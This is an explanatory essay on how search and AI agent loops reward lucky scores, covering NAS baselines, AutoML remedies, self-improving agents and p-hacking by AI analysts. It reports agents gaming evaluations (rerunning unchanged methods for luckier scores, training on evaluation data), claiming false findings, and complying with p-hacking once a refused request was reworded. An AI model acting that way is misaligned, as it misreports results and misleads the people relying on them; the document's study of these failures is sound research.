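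Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that earlier papers had used very weak random baselines. On a standard language task, the papers introducing two leading methods, ENAS and DARTS, had evaluated one random architecture and eight, respectively. Li and Talwalkar stopped unpromising candidates early, which let them try more than 300 in about the computing time DARTS needed. Their random search reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) of 56.4, compared with published figures of 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. On an image task, random search had an error of 2.85% and ENAS 2.89%.

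A second version, with all the random candidates sharing one set of trained weights, reached 55.5 and beat DARTS. Li and Talwalkar repeated it with other seeds and got 56.5. The gap between those two scores is larger than the gap between DARTS and their plain random search. They also checked 12 recent architecture-search papers from major conferences and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

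In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling, the easier baseline, on five image datasets. They trained the chosen architectures in the same way as random ones from the same search space. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the chosen architectures did worse on average than the random ones.

One reason was that the search spaces contained few bad options. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the most popular space, and all had accuracies between 96.2% and 97.6%. Retraining an architecture with another seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to reorder the rankings substantially. Better training procedures added more than three points. Most of the accuracy came from the design of the space and the training procedure, and it would often have been fair to conclude that any architecture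 in the space would do.

Search has looked more useful where the options differ more. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tuned 14 settings of the autoresearch script, whose default scores about 0.991 bits per byte. Random search lowered this to 0.9873 on average, and TPE, a classical method, lowered it to 0.9768. More than half of the random trials ran out of memory, but they failed quickly, so random search completed about 250 trials against about 280 for TPE. The winning trials were chosen by these same evaluation scores, which makes every method look better than it is, but the gap is about five times the variation between repeated runs.

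Language models did worse when they could change only those 14 settings. Two such methods did worse than random search, and one of them, at 0.9904, barely improved on the default. An agent that could edit the code freely reached 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, about the same as TPE.

In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model designs a starting network and a set of alternative parts, and a conventional algorithm then searches the combinations. Random search and an evolutionary algorithm each won on three of six tasks. The search space mattered far more than the algorithm. On one image task, random search had an error of 11.3% after 160 trials in the space the language model designed and 69.1% after 1,000 trials in an older one.

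Jeong and colleagues also repeated the whole process with ten seeds. The search reliably improved on the starting network in three of the six tasks. In the other three, the average test error was slightly higher after the search, although the median error on the evaluation set fell in two of them. A keep-if-better rule would often have accepted these changes.

They report the best network other than the starting one. If the starting network were eligible, a search that found nothing better would return it, and readers would not see that the search had contributed nothing. Excluding it makes null results visible in a paper, but someone who wants to use the network should include the starting one among the options.

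### Why reused benchmarks overfit less than theory allows

The evidence suggests that tuning's tendency to reward luck has done limited damage to machine-learning research as a whole, even though thousands of researchers have tuned models on the same few benchmarks for years. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews two studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Models scored clearly lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over. Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants see a public leaderboard but the final ranking uses separate data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

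One possible explanation, which Mania and colleagues (2019) argue for, is that competing models make very similar predictions, so there are fewer truly different candidates than submissions. Another is that overfitting a test set is harder when each example has many possible labels, as Feldman and colleagues (2019) show.

Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies have short descriptions. A researcher may look at thousands of scores, but the final recipe is often a short list of familiar choices. Their argument goes as follows:

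1. One agent, the explorer, searches with the help of the evaluation set. Its strategy then goes into a message of limited length.
2. A second agent, the reproducer, receives only that message and the training data, and builds a model.
3. There are finitely many possible messages. Once the training data and random choices are fixed, each message leads to one particular model, whatever the evaluation set contains.
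4. The reproducer's model therefore comes from a list that was fixed in advance, so the usual bound for fixed candidates applies even though the explorer's search was adaptive.

This is Blum and Hardt's bound for k fixed classifiers, with k replaced by the number of possible messages. It doesn't depend on how long the explorer searched.

They tested the idea with Claude Opus agents on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. At 41 points where the explorer had found a new best model, they compressed its strategy into a message of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reproducer beat the explorer's score or came within 5% of it in 38 of the 41 cases. With an empty message, it matched only the explorer's first attempt, so the messages carried useful information.

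In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model was a new best. On all eight tasks, it did at least as well on fresh data as an explorer that saw full scores. The calculation here counts possible histories of yes-or-no answers instead of messages. With 50 attempts, about 14 million possible histories lead to a seventh improvement, which gives a margin of 4.7 points for 5,000 examples. A sharper calculation for classification gave margins between about 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the task and the stage of the search.

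To try to make the theory fail, they also gave explorers direct access to the evaluation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. Some explorers trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the evaluation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. Reproducers with 128-token messages failed to match any of those 38. They also failed to match 6 of the other 64, so the test sometimes raises false alarms.

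This is good evidence that agents which see only scores don't gradually memorise the evaluation set. But the formal guarantee for written messages is much weaker than the experimental evidence. Assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token message and 5,000 examples give a margin of about 20 points, because the bound counts every possible string, including gibberish. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Both experiments assume that the evaluation data was not in the language model's training data.

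Short descriptions also offer little protection against small lucky gains. "Use random seed 137" is very short, but a gain from it can be pure luck. The bound limits how far a score can be from the truth, but a margin of one or two points is too wide to show whether a gain of 0.1 points is real. The 5% tolerance for a successful reproduction is also generous, since the whole improvement from the default to TPE's result in the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues was only about 1.4%.

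A benchmark can remain useful for years even if many individual tuning runs end on the wrong configuration. Large improvements usually hold up on new data, but the choice among nearly equal configurations can depend mostly on luck, especially when the evaluation set is small.

### Remedies inside AutoML

The most direct remedy is to keep the default unless the search's winner beats it on data the search never used. Adding the default to the list of candidates isn't enough, because one of several hundred candidates will often beat it by chance. But reserving data for the final comparison leaves less for the search. According to Schneider and colleagues, Lévesque (2018) tuned one type of model on 118 datasets and found that choosing the final configuration on a separate set made performance on new data worse. However, Lévesque used that set to choose among many configurations, which is harder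 than comparing one winner with one default.

The *one-standard-error rule*, which dates from a 1984 book on decision trees, selects the simplest configuration whose score is within one standard error of the best. An AutoML system could treat the default as the simplest option and keep it whenever it falls within that range. If 100 equally good candidates had independent noise, the rule would rarely keep the default, because the best score would be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average. But candidates scored on the same examples have much of their noise in common, so the rule keeps the default more often than that calculation suggests. Dunias and colleagues (2024) found, however, that in small medical datasets the rule can produce models whose predicted risks are badly wrong.

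Another option is to *reshuffle the splits*, drawing a new division into training and evaluation data for every configuration. A search that uses a single split can settle on a configuration that happens to suit that split. Across all of Nagler and colleagues' random-search runs, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common. But with a single held-out split and the area under the ROC curve as the metric, it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to better final choices. It also made the winner's score more misleading, as we would expect when each candidate's score depends partly on its own independently drawn split.

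*Nested cross-validation*, which Cawley and Talbot's paper did much to promote, doesn't prevent overtuning, but it can reveal whether tuning is worthwhile. It works like this:

1. Divide the data into, say, five parts and set one aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other four, using cross-validation within them to choose a winner.
3. Train the winner and the default on those four parts, and score both on the part set aside.
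4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the results.

If nested cross-validation shows that the tuned models do no better than the default on average, the user has a reason to skip the tuning. But with 500 configurations and five folds in both the inner and outer loops, it trains about 12,500 models, compared with 2,500 for a single search. It also evaluates the tuning procedure as a whole, so it doesn't establish how well the particular configuration from a final search will perform.

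Everything someone tunes has to go inside the inner search. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that people often try several ways of preparing the data, such as different treatments of missing values, without realising that this is also tuning. If they choose the best treatment first and then run nested cross-validation, the performance estimate will still tend to be too optimistic.

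A search can also stop when the remaining gain is too small to measure. Makarova and colleagues (2022) designed such a rule for Bayesian optimization. It uses the search's statistical model to set an upper limit on how much any untried configuration could plausibly improve on the best one found so far. The search ends when this limit falls below the standard deviation of the best configuration's cross-validation estimate. For example, if that standard deviation is one point and the largest plausible gain is 0.6 points, the search stops.

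Schneider and colleagues tested the rule on searches of up to 250 configurations. It cut the odds of overtuning by about 40%, and where overtuning still occurred, it was about a quarter smaller. But the final configurations did worse on new data almost as often as they did better, partly because some searches stopped before finding a real improvement. The rule also depends on an estimate of noise that is hard to get right, since no unbiased estimate of the variance of cross-validation exists. When the search stops, it still returns the configuration with the highest score so far, so a user who wants the option of keeping the default needs to compare the two separately.

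## Agents that build on gains that were not real

In most AutoML searches, a lucky score can make the search return the wrong configuration, but it doesn't corrupt the other configurations. When a loop keeps editing one incumbent, each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next, so a change accepted because of a lucky score stays in the code. Often that score also becomes the one later candidates must beat, and the false gain is recorded in the notes the agent reads before choosing its next idea.

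Several studies from 2026 give an idea of how often agents make this mistake and what follows from it.

### Agents' verdicts and the logged results

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 119 existing runs in which AI agents worked on open-ended research and engineering tasks. A language model picked out the places where an agent read an experiment's result and stated what it showed. The paper calls such a statement a verdict. A program then checked that every passage the model quoted appeared in the log.

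Verdicts could be compared with logged results for two of the three benchmarks. In the nanoGPT speedrun, agents try to beat the record for training a small language model quickly. In Chip-Bench, they optimise a hardware design that a hidden grader scores. The comparison covers 310 speedrun and 150 Chip-Bench experiments. An improvement counts as real only if it beat the best earlier result in the same run.

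| Agent's verdict | Real improvement, speedrun | Real improvement, Chip-Bench | Agent built on it, speedrun | Agent built on it, Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, edits that the agents called improvements were far more likely to be real improvements than edits they called failures. But about five in six claimed improvements were not real, because rerunning the same configuration changes the loss by more than most edits do. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on a win that was not real.

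On Chip-Bench, experiments that agents called improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than experiments they gave no verdict on. Agents gave verdicts on only 24% of their Chip-Bench experiments, so the 29% figure probably rests on a few dozen cases, too few to rule out that the verdicts were slightly informative. Agents also built on supposed failures at least as often as on supposed improvements, so their verdicts had little visible effect on what they did next.

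An edit counts as a real improvement only if it beats the best result of the run. An agent that calls an edit an improvement may mean only that it beat the version it started from, so the 16% and 29% may understate how many of these edits helped at all.

### The KEEP ratchet

An agent that wrongly believes an idea worked can still change its mind later. It is harder to recover when the loop has already written the idea into the code. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, describe this risk in an industrial system that improves the recommendation models of DASHEN, a gaming-community app from the Chinese company NetEase. Language-model agents propose a change and write the code. A conventional program then trains the model, scores it once, and takes one of three actions:

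- **KEEP** applies if the score rises by at least a set threshold and no protected metric falls too far. The change goes into the working code, and later candidates start from it.
- **PACK** applies to smaller gains. The system stores the change but leaves the working code alone.
- **DISCARD** applies to everything else.

As with the 83 equal candidates earlier, a few lucky promotions can raise the recorded score while true performance stays the same or falls. Zhang and colleagues call this the *KEEP ratchet*, because each promotion moves the baseline and the loop never retests the new one.

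They could not work out how often it happened. Their logs contain 1,586 completed evaluations. The system chose KEEP for 3.8% of those in one part of the app and 5.0% of those in the other, or about 70 changes in all. Many log entries don't include the threshold in force at the time, so they used 0.001 as a common reference. The middle half of the measured score changes spanned about 0.0012, so this threshold is smaller than the ordinary spread between candidates.

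That spread mixes real differences with luck. If it were all luck, and the scores followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 13% or 14% of worthless candidates would pass a threshold of 0.001. The actual pass rates were 4.7% in one part of the app and 8.5% in the other. The logs are therefore equally compatible with promotions that were mostly lucky and promotions that were mostly real.

Running the same code several times would help distinguish real gains from noise. AutoLR has an option that raises the threshold when scores are noisy, but it was off in the audited configuration, and the logs contain too few repeated runs to estimate the noise afterwards.

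Some of the changes were probably useful. Engineers choose which candidates to test on live users, and each of nine launches had a reported gain in at least one of three main measures of use. But the logs don't link those launches to particular KEEP decisions. Because people still control the live tests and the final rollout, the immediate harm from the ratchet is mostly a misleading search and wasted experiments.

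### How much identical runs differ

Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, measured the noise in their loop. Their agent is a language model that controls a simulated robot arm, and the loop can change only the written rules and facts that the model reads. They ran the unchanged agent three times on the same 51 tasks. It completed 30, 30 and 31 of them, but these totals were similar only because changes in the outcomes of 20 tasks mostly cancelled out between runs.

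These figures determine how large a gain has to be before the loop can reliably detect it:

1. Each of the 20 tasks had one outcome twice and the other once, so two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree about it.
2. The chance that a task changes outcome between two identical runs is therefore about (20 × 2/3)/51, or 0.26.
3. This is the fraction d in the earlier formula for paired tests. Solved for the gain, with 80% power instead of 90%, that formula gives a smallest detectable gain of about (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.26/n) for n paired runs.

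For one of their test sets, which has 33 tasks, this is 25 percentage points if each version attempts every task once and 14 points if it attempts each three times.

Their acceptance rule is much looser than that. Each version attempts 24 validation tasks three times, and the loop keeps a candidate that succeeds at least three more times out of 72 and is no less safe. A candidate with no real effect gets those three extra successes about 28% of the time. With four such candidates in a row, the chance of keeping at least one would be roughly 73%. Yang and Xu chose the loose rule deliberately and judged the results on kinds of task that the loop never used.

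On those tasks, the original agent succeeded 42 times out of 99. The final versions from five improvement runs succeeded between 60 and 84 times. These gains are too large to be noise, so a loop with a permissive rule can still make real progress when large improvements are available.

A simpler loop kept every new set of lessons without testing it, and its agent's successes fell from 42 to 24. In the third round, success on the training tasks was still rising while success on the new tasks halved. The lessons had begun to name particular training tasks and prescribe fixed positions for the arm. This only suggests that testing changes before keeping them helps, because the simpler loop also lacked several other parts of the full system, such as the memory of earlier candidates.

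A false acceptance can also happen when the incumbent scores low by chance. Yang and Xu also let the system rewrite the instructions it followed when proposing new rules. The system adopted one rewrite that had 112 successes out of 144, compared with 83 for the incumbent instructions. But nearly identical incumbent instructions had scored 117 in an earlier attempt, so the 83 may have been low by chance. In fresh runs, the new instructions again did better on average, but with only three runs of each version, the one-sided p-values were 0.15 and 0.10 on the two test sets, so the advantage remains uncertain.

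Chen and Feng (2026), in *MedForge-RSI*, found that the best result of a large study could disappear when repeated. Their system helps a fixed model detect faked medical images by letting it write notes and image-analysis tools over 20 rounds. The best of 49 configurations scored 87.0% on the main test set, but two more runs with fresh training images scored 76.5% and 74.5%. The three runs average 79.3%, almost the same as the 79.5% the model scores with no learning.

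Another configuration, which combines three separate analyses of the model's errors, held up better, scoring 86.5% and 81.5% in two runs, for an average of 84.0%. Two runs are not many, but the first also scored 87.9% on a larger test of 2,000 images, compared with 76.5% for the unchanged model.

In the same study, a bug in the scoring code made every candidate tie with the incumbent for one batch of runs, so the loop accepted every proposed change. The configuration that later scored 87.0% finished at 69.5% in that batch. Chen and Feng credit the acceptance test with the whole 17.5-point difference, but this compares the faulty run with the luckiest of the three good ones. Against their average, the loss is about 10 points, which is still large. Without a working test, the loop left the detector about 10 points worse than doing nothing.

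Chen and Feng also report that scores tended to peak early and then decline. Across 18 configurations, the final version scored 3.0 points below the best round on average. Part of that drop is probably the winner's curse, since each score comes from only 200 images and has a margin of error of about 5 points.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with test scores. It also keeps an archive of many coding agents instead of a single incumbent. Each round works like this:

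1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. It usually gives a language model the log of one task that the parent failed, and the model proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to carry out the proposal.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and dozens more if it does well enough. Its results decide whether it joins the archive.

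In the main run on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the best agent's score reached 50%. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analyzed the public logs of six runs and found little support for the explanation that the agents learned from their failures and became better at improving themselves.

The average edit in the main run raised the score by 1.1 percentage points. A typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. As the agents improved, the average change in score fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations.

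Edits also showed no sign of helping most with the failures that prompted them. Across 145 edits from all six runs, the new agent solved the task that prompted the edit 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. This difference could be due to chance, but an advantage of eight percentage points for the chosen task would probably have been detectable.

Self-editing did seem to help agents produce code that worked. On SWE-bench, the share of attempts that yielded a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. In a comparison run where the initial agent made all the edits to its descendants, the share fell from 42% to 23%. The initial agent apparently had more and more trouble editing code that no longer resembled its own.

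Selection could explain most of the rise, because some edits can help even when the average effect is near zero. The measured changes in the main run had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, and He estimated from another run that noise alone would give about 3.3. The true effects would then have a standard deviation of √(7.2² − 3.3²), or 6.4 points. That is about twice the noise, so the system could pick out the edits that were much better than average.

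To check whether this would be enough, He simulated the run with edits whose true effects averaged zero. The median best score in the simulation was 51%, close to the 50% observed. In a third run, which had no archive, every working agent replaced its parent regardless of score. That run's best score was only 23.3%, up from 20% at the start, and the simulation gave 24%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can make real progress even though its edits are about as likely to hurt as to help. In the main run, agents inherited about 65% of the measured score differences between their parents, which is further evidence that those differences weren't mostly luck. The archive should also limit the damage from a false acceptance, because a lucky agent may attract more edits than its true performance justifies, but its ancestors remain available as parents. Autoresearch has no such fallback, and the gains it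 pursues are often smaller than its measurement noise.

The simulation shows only that selection could have produced these results, and its settings came from the runs it was meant to explain. The system also scored each agent only once, so the noise estimate is rough. The language models in these runs, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far behind those of late 2026, and edits by a current model may well help more on average.

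### Whether the gains hold in new settings

People who use a loop's final version need to know whether it works on something the loop never tuned on. Yang and Xu found that a real gain may not carry over. When they gave one of their improved sets of rules to a different language model, its successes fell from 21 to 13 out of 99.

Anthropic ran this kind of check on its automated alignment researchers in two studies. In the first, from April 2026, nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They were scored on the *performance gap recovered*, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers reached 0.23 on chat data after seven days of tuning known methods.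 The agents reached 0.97 in five more days.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let agents submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which they acknowledge essentially made the test set a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds and used the one with the best score to train the next generation, so each generation built on scores that were high by luck.

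The team then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding data, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Much of its gain was therefore real. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate on coding.

One of the agents' methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.5 points, within the noise floor, when tested with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the record of 0.97. They also suspect that they adapted it poorly, since they tried only one simple way of extracting the model's preferences. The result is therefore weak evidence against the agents' best work, but it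 shows that a large gain on small models can nearly disappear elsewhere.

The later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had stronger safeguards. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, the agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. Their overall score was the geometric mean of their progress on each benchmark, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero. The agents never saw the test examples, and the researchers hid another benchmark from them completely.

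The gains held up well:

- On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems.
- The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger.
- In Petri, an automated audit that tests a model's behaviour over several turns of conversation, the selected methods did better than the untrained model on almost every problem.

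The Petri audits are the cleanest of these tests, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. The variety of benchmarks also seems to have mattered, since the result did not generalise when the agents tuned on just one.

The exact scores still deserve some caution. Chen and colleagues point out that each winner was the best of about 150 methods, which biases its tuning score upward. In 26 of 1,601 cases, an agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier result. Tests of the final method don't show which of the steps leading to it were real improvements.

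In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 60 hours of work, but in this trial the agent was tuning on Petri itself, so the 65% is weak evidence of how the model would behave in new settings. The researchers also did not test whether any of the study's gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

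## P-hacking by people and by AI analysts

*P-hacking* means trying several analyses of the same data and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. Scientists did this long before anyone automated it. It works much like keep-if-better, with analyses as the candidates and the p-value as the score. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

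*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, which reported that larger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers get children to eat more apples. Investigators later found that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until something became significant, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

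### How ordinary choices add up

As with the 83 rounds of testing earlier, the chance that m independent tests at the 5% level all avoid a false positive is 0.95^m. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^m, which is 26% for six tests and 64% for twenty.

Different analyses of one dataset overlap, so they aren't independent, and the formula doesn't show how much a typical researcher's choices matter. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) estimated the effect of those choices with a simulation in *False-Positive Psychology*. They drew 15,000 random samples with no effect in them, usually with 20 people per group, and allowed some choices that researchers commonly make. They counted a false positive if any of the permitted analyses was significant.

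| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| A. Measure two related outcomes, and test each of them and their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 people per group and test again if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| C. Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and choose which to compare | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
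| All four | 60.7% |

By the formula, about 18 independent tests would give 60.7%. A researcher could make each of these choices in good faith without thinking of them as 18 tests. To demonstrate the problem, Simmons and colleagues used similar freedoms in a real experiment and got a significant result suggesting that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students about a year and a half younger.

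*Preregistration* stops researchers from choosing an analysis based on its result. Before collecting data, the researcher writes down the hypothesis, the outcome measures, the rules for excluding data and the analysis, then files the plan with a registry that timestamps it. This leaves only one main test, with the intended false positive rate of 5%. The protection depends on the data not existing yet, because otherwise the researcher could try many analyses first and register the one that gave the best result.

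A dishonest researcher could also register many plans and mention only the one that worked. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) requires plans to become public after an embargo.

### What agents conclude when there is nothing to find

AI agents now do whole analyses, from cleaning the data to writing the conclusion. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) measured how often they report a discovery in data that contain none. The study tested four agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights.

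In each sample, an agent received 700 months of simulated market returns and eight unnamed series that might predict them. It had 40 calls for running code and recording each *specification* (choice of model and variables) it tried. Its task was to build a model that it believed would forecast later returns better than the historical mean, the average of all returns so far. The instructions allowed a null result, since the agent could conclude that its model would beat the mean, that it would not, or that it had found nothing and was stopping.

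Liu generated the returns from the equation

return next month = μ + β × (predictor this month) + noise.

In 110 of the 350 samples, β was zero and no predictor worked. In the other 240, one of the eight predictors worked but explained at most 1% of the variation in returns.

Liu ran a conventional test on the same samples for comparison. It regressed returns on each of the eight predictors and on the average return of the past 12 months, then applied *Holm's correction*, a slightly less strict alternative to Bonferroni's, for the nine tests. This procedure found a predictor in 8% of the samples that had none. That is above its nominal 5%, but chance could explain the difference in 110 samples. The agents claimed success more often, at 16% for Sol, 34% for Opus, 35% for Qwen and 44% for Terra.

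In 80 of the null samples, Liu counted how often at least one of the eight predictors looked significant by itself. An analyst who skipped the correction and reported any such predictor would have had a false-positive rate of 51%. (This was high by chance, since a larger simulation gave 39%.) On the same 80 samples, the rate was 16% for Sol and between 36% and 42% for the other three agents. Sol was clearly doing something stricter, but the others did only moderately better than an uncorrected search.

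A lenient analyst detects more real signals as well as more false ones. When the real predictor was at its strongest, Terra detected it in 84% of samples, Opus in 74% and Sol in 57%, against 56% for the conventional test. To compare them at equal leniency, Liu loosened the test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's. The three commercial agents then did between 10 points worse and 11 points better than the test, depending on the agent and the method of matching, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Qwen was at least 26 points worse. However, the design favours the test, which checks directly for the one kind of signal that the samples could contain.

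### One sentence about the evidence required

Under the original instructions, each agent decided how much evidence was enough. Liu then added one sentence telling the agents to claim success only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried. The sentence didn't specify a test or a method of accounting for the search.

| Agent | False positives before | False positives after | Signals detected before | Signals detected after |
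|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

(The "before" figures for Sol and Terra come from new runs, because OpenAI may have changed the models behind those names since the first experiment.)

On the samples with no signal, 100 verdicts changed from success to no success, and none changed the other way. The agents evidently could apply a stricter standard but didn't by default.

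A stricter threshold normally detects fewer signals. When the conventional test is tuned to roughly the same false-positive rate as Opus, it detects about 39% of the strongest signals. Opus detected 45%, so its loss of detection was no greater than expected. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detects about 25%, compared with 15% for Terra and 6% for Sol. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that Sol in particular mostly stopped claiming anything.

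This changes how informative a null verdict is. Suppose half of all datasets contain a signal of the strongest kind. Without the added sentence, a claim of success from Opus is correct with probability 74/(74 + 34), or 69%. With it, the probability is 45/(45 + 3), or 94%. But when Sol finds nothing under the stricter rule, the chance that a signal is present is still 94/(94 + 100), or 48%, barely below the initial 50%. Without the rule, it was 34%. Sol's null verdict under the rule is therefore very weak evidence of no effect, because the test has almost no power.

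Liu also tested whether a sentence about earlier research changed how often the three commercial agents claimed success. The agents analysed the same 160 samples, some with a signal and some without, under three versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one added that prior research pointed to a genuine signal, and one added that forecasting of this kind was very unlikely to work. Opus claimed success in 32% of samples with the sceptical sentence, 46% with neutral instructions and 61% with the optimistic sentence. In the same order, the rates were 19%, 38% and 59% for Sol, and 34%, 68% and 87% for Terra.

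Some shift in the verdict is defensible, because an analyst who hears of good earlier evidence may reasonably need less new evidence to be convinced. But readers usually treat the verdict as a report on the new data, so those who also know the earlier research count it twice. The optimistic sentence also raised the number of claims in samples with no signal.

This experiment was flawed because its simulated returns reused a limited pool of random shocks, and some of Terra's models exploited the repeats. When Liu recoded those runs in the way least favourable to the finding, the gap between Terra's optimistic and sceptical rates shrank from 53 points to 42.

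The agents' stated confidence did little to help identify bad claims. When the commercial agents claimed success, they gave their models an average chance of 59% to 69% of beating the historical mean over the next 360 months, but the models did so in 35% to 48% of those cases. The stated probabilities added almost nothing to the agents' verdicts in predicting which models would beat the mean.

### When the instructions ask for a finding

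Liu's agents could report that they had found nothing. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, instead told agents that a team needed a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. The data came from an imaginary trial of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants, and the programme had no effect on anything. The agents could choose among nine outcomes, each measured at 6 and 12 months, and could also choose the subgroup and the regression details.

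Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol 88% and GPT-6 Luna 98%. Eighteen independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance 60% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 76 tests. Luna was therefore probably exploiting the choice of subgroup and regression as well as the choice of outcome.

Sol's false-positive rate was 88% here, compared with 16% to 20% in Liu's task, where it could report a null result. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the wording alone. But an agent asked for a finding had no obvious way to succeed by reporting that the programme had no effect.

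Some agents corrected for the number of analyses they had run, but this didn't solve the problem, for the same reason that counting tests doesn't correct for adaptive reuse of data.

Agents behave differently when someone openly asks for misconduct. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex reanalysed the data of four published papers that had reported null results. Both agents refused a plain request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. Asher and colleagues then asked instead for an upper-bound estimate, telling the agents to explore alternative approaches and report the most significant result. Both agents complied, and wrote nested loops that ran through combinations of statistical settings.

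Reporting a range of estimates from different reasonable analyses is a legitimate way to show uncertainty. The reworded request used that justification but asked only for the most significant end of the range.

Refusals can also depend on luck. Kawahara and Iwase (2026), in *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか* ("How far does generative AI refuse research misconduct?"), asked chatbots to take dubious steps. Claude consistently refused to remove outliers after the fact to make a result significant, but ChatGPT did it 30% of the time and Gemini more than 80%. A less obvious request was to decide when to stop the experiment based on its results, which resembles freedom B in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues. All three chatbots complied with it at least 75% of the time. The formula for repeated tests also applies to repeated requests. If a chatbot complies 30% of the time and each attempt is independent,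 the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

### Same estimates, different verdict

P-hacking normally changes the reported estimate. An agent can also leave its estimates mostly unchanged and draw a different conclusion from them. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) measured these two effects separately.

Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each tested whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already tested on the same survey data. Each did the whole analysis 20 times under each prompt. With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3.

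The agents then received a confirmatory prompt to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code now supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, and Codex in 5. The estimates changed much less. The share that were significant in the predicted direction rose from 19% to 26% in an average Claude Code run and from 23% to 25% in an average Codex run.

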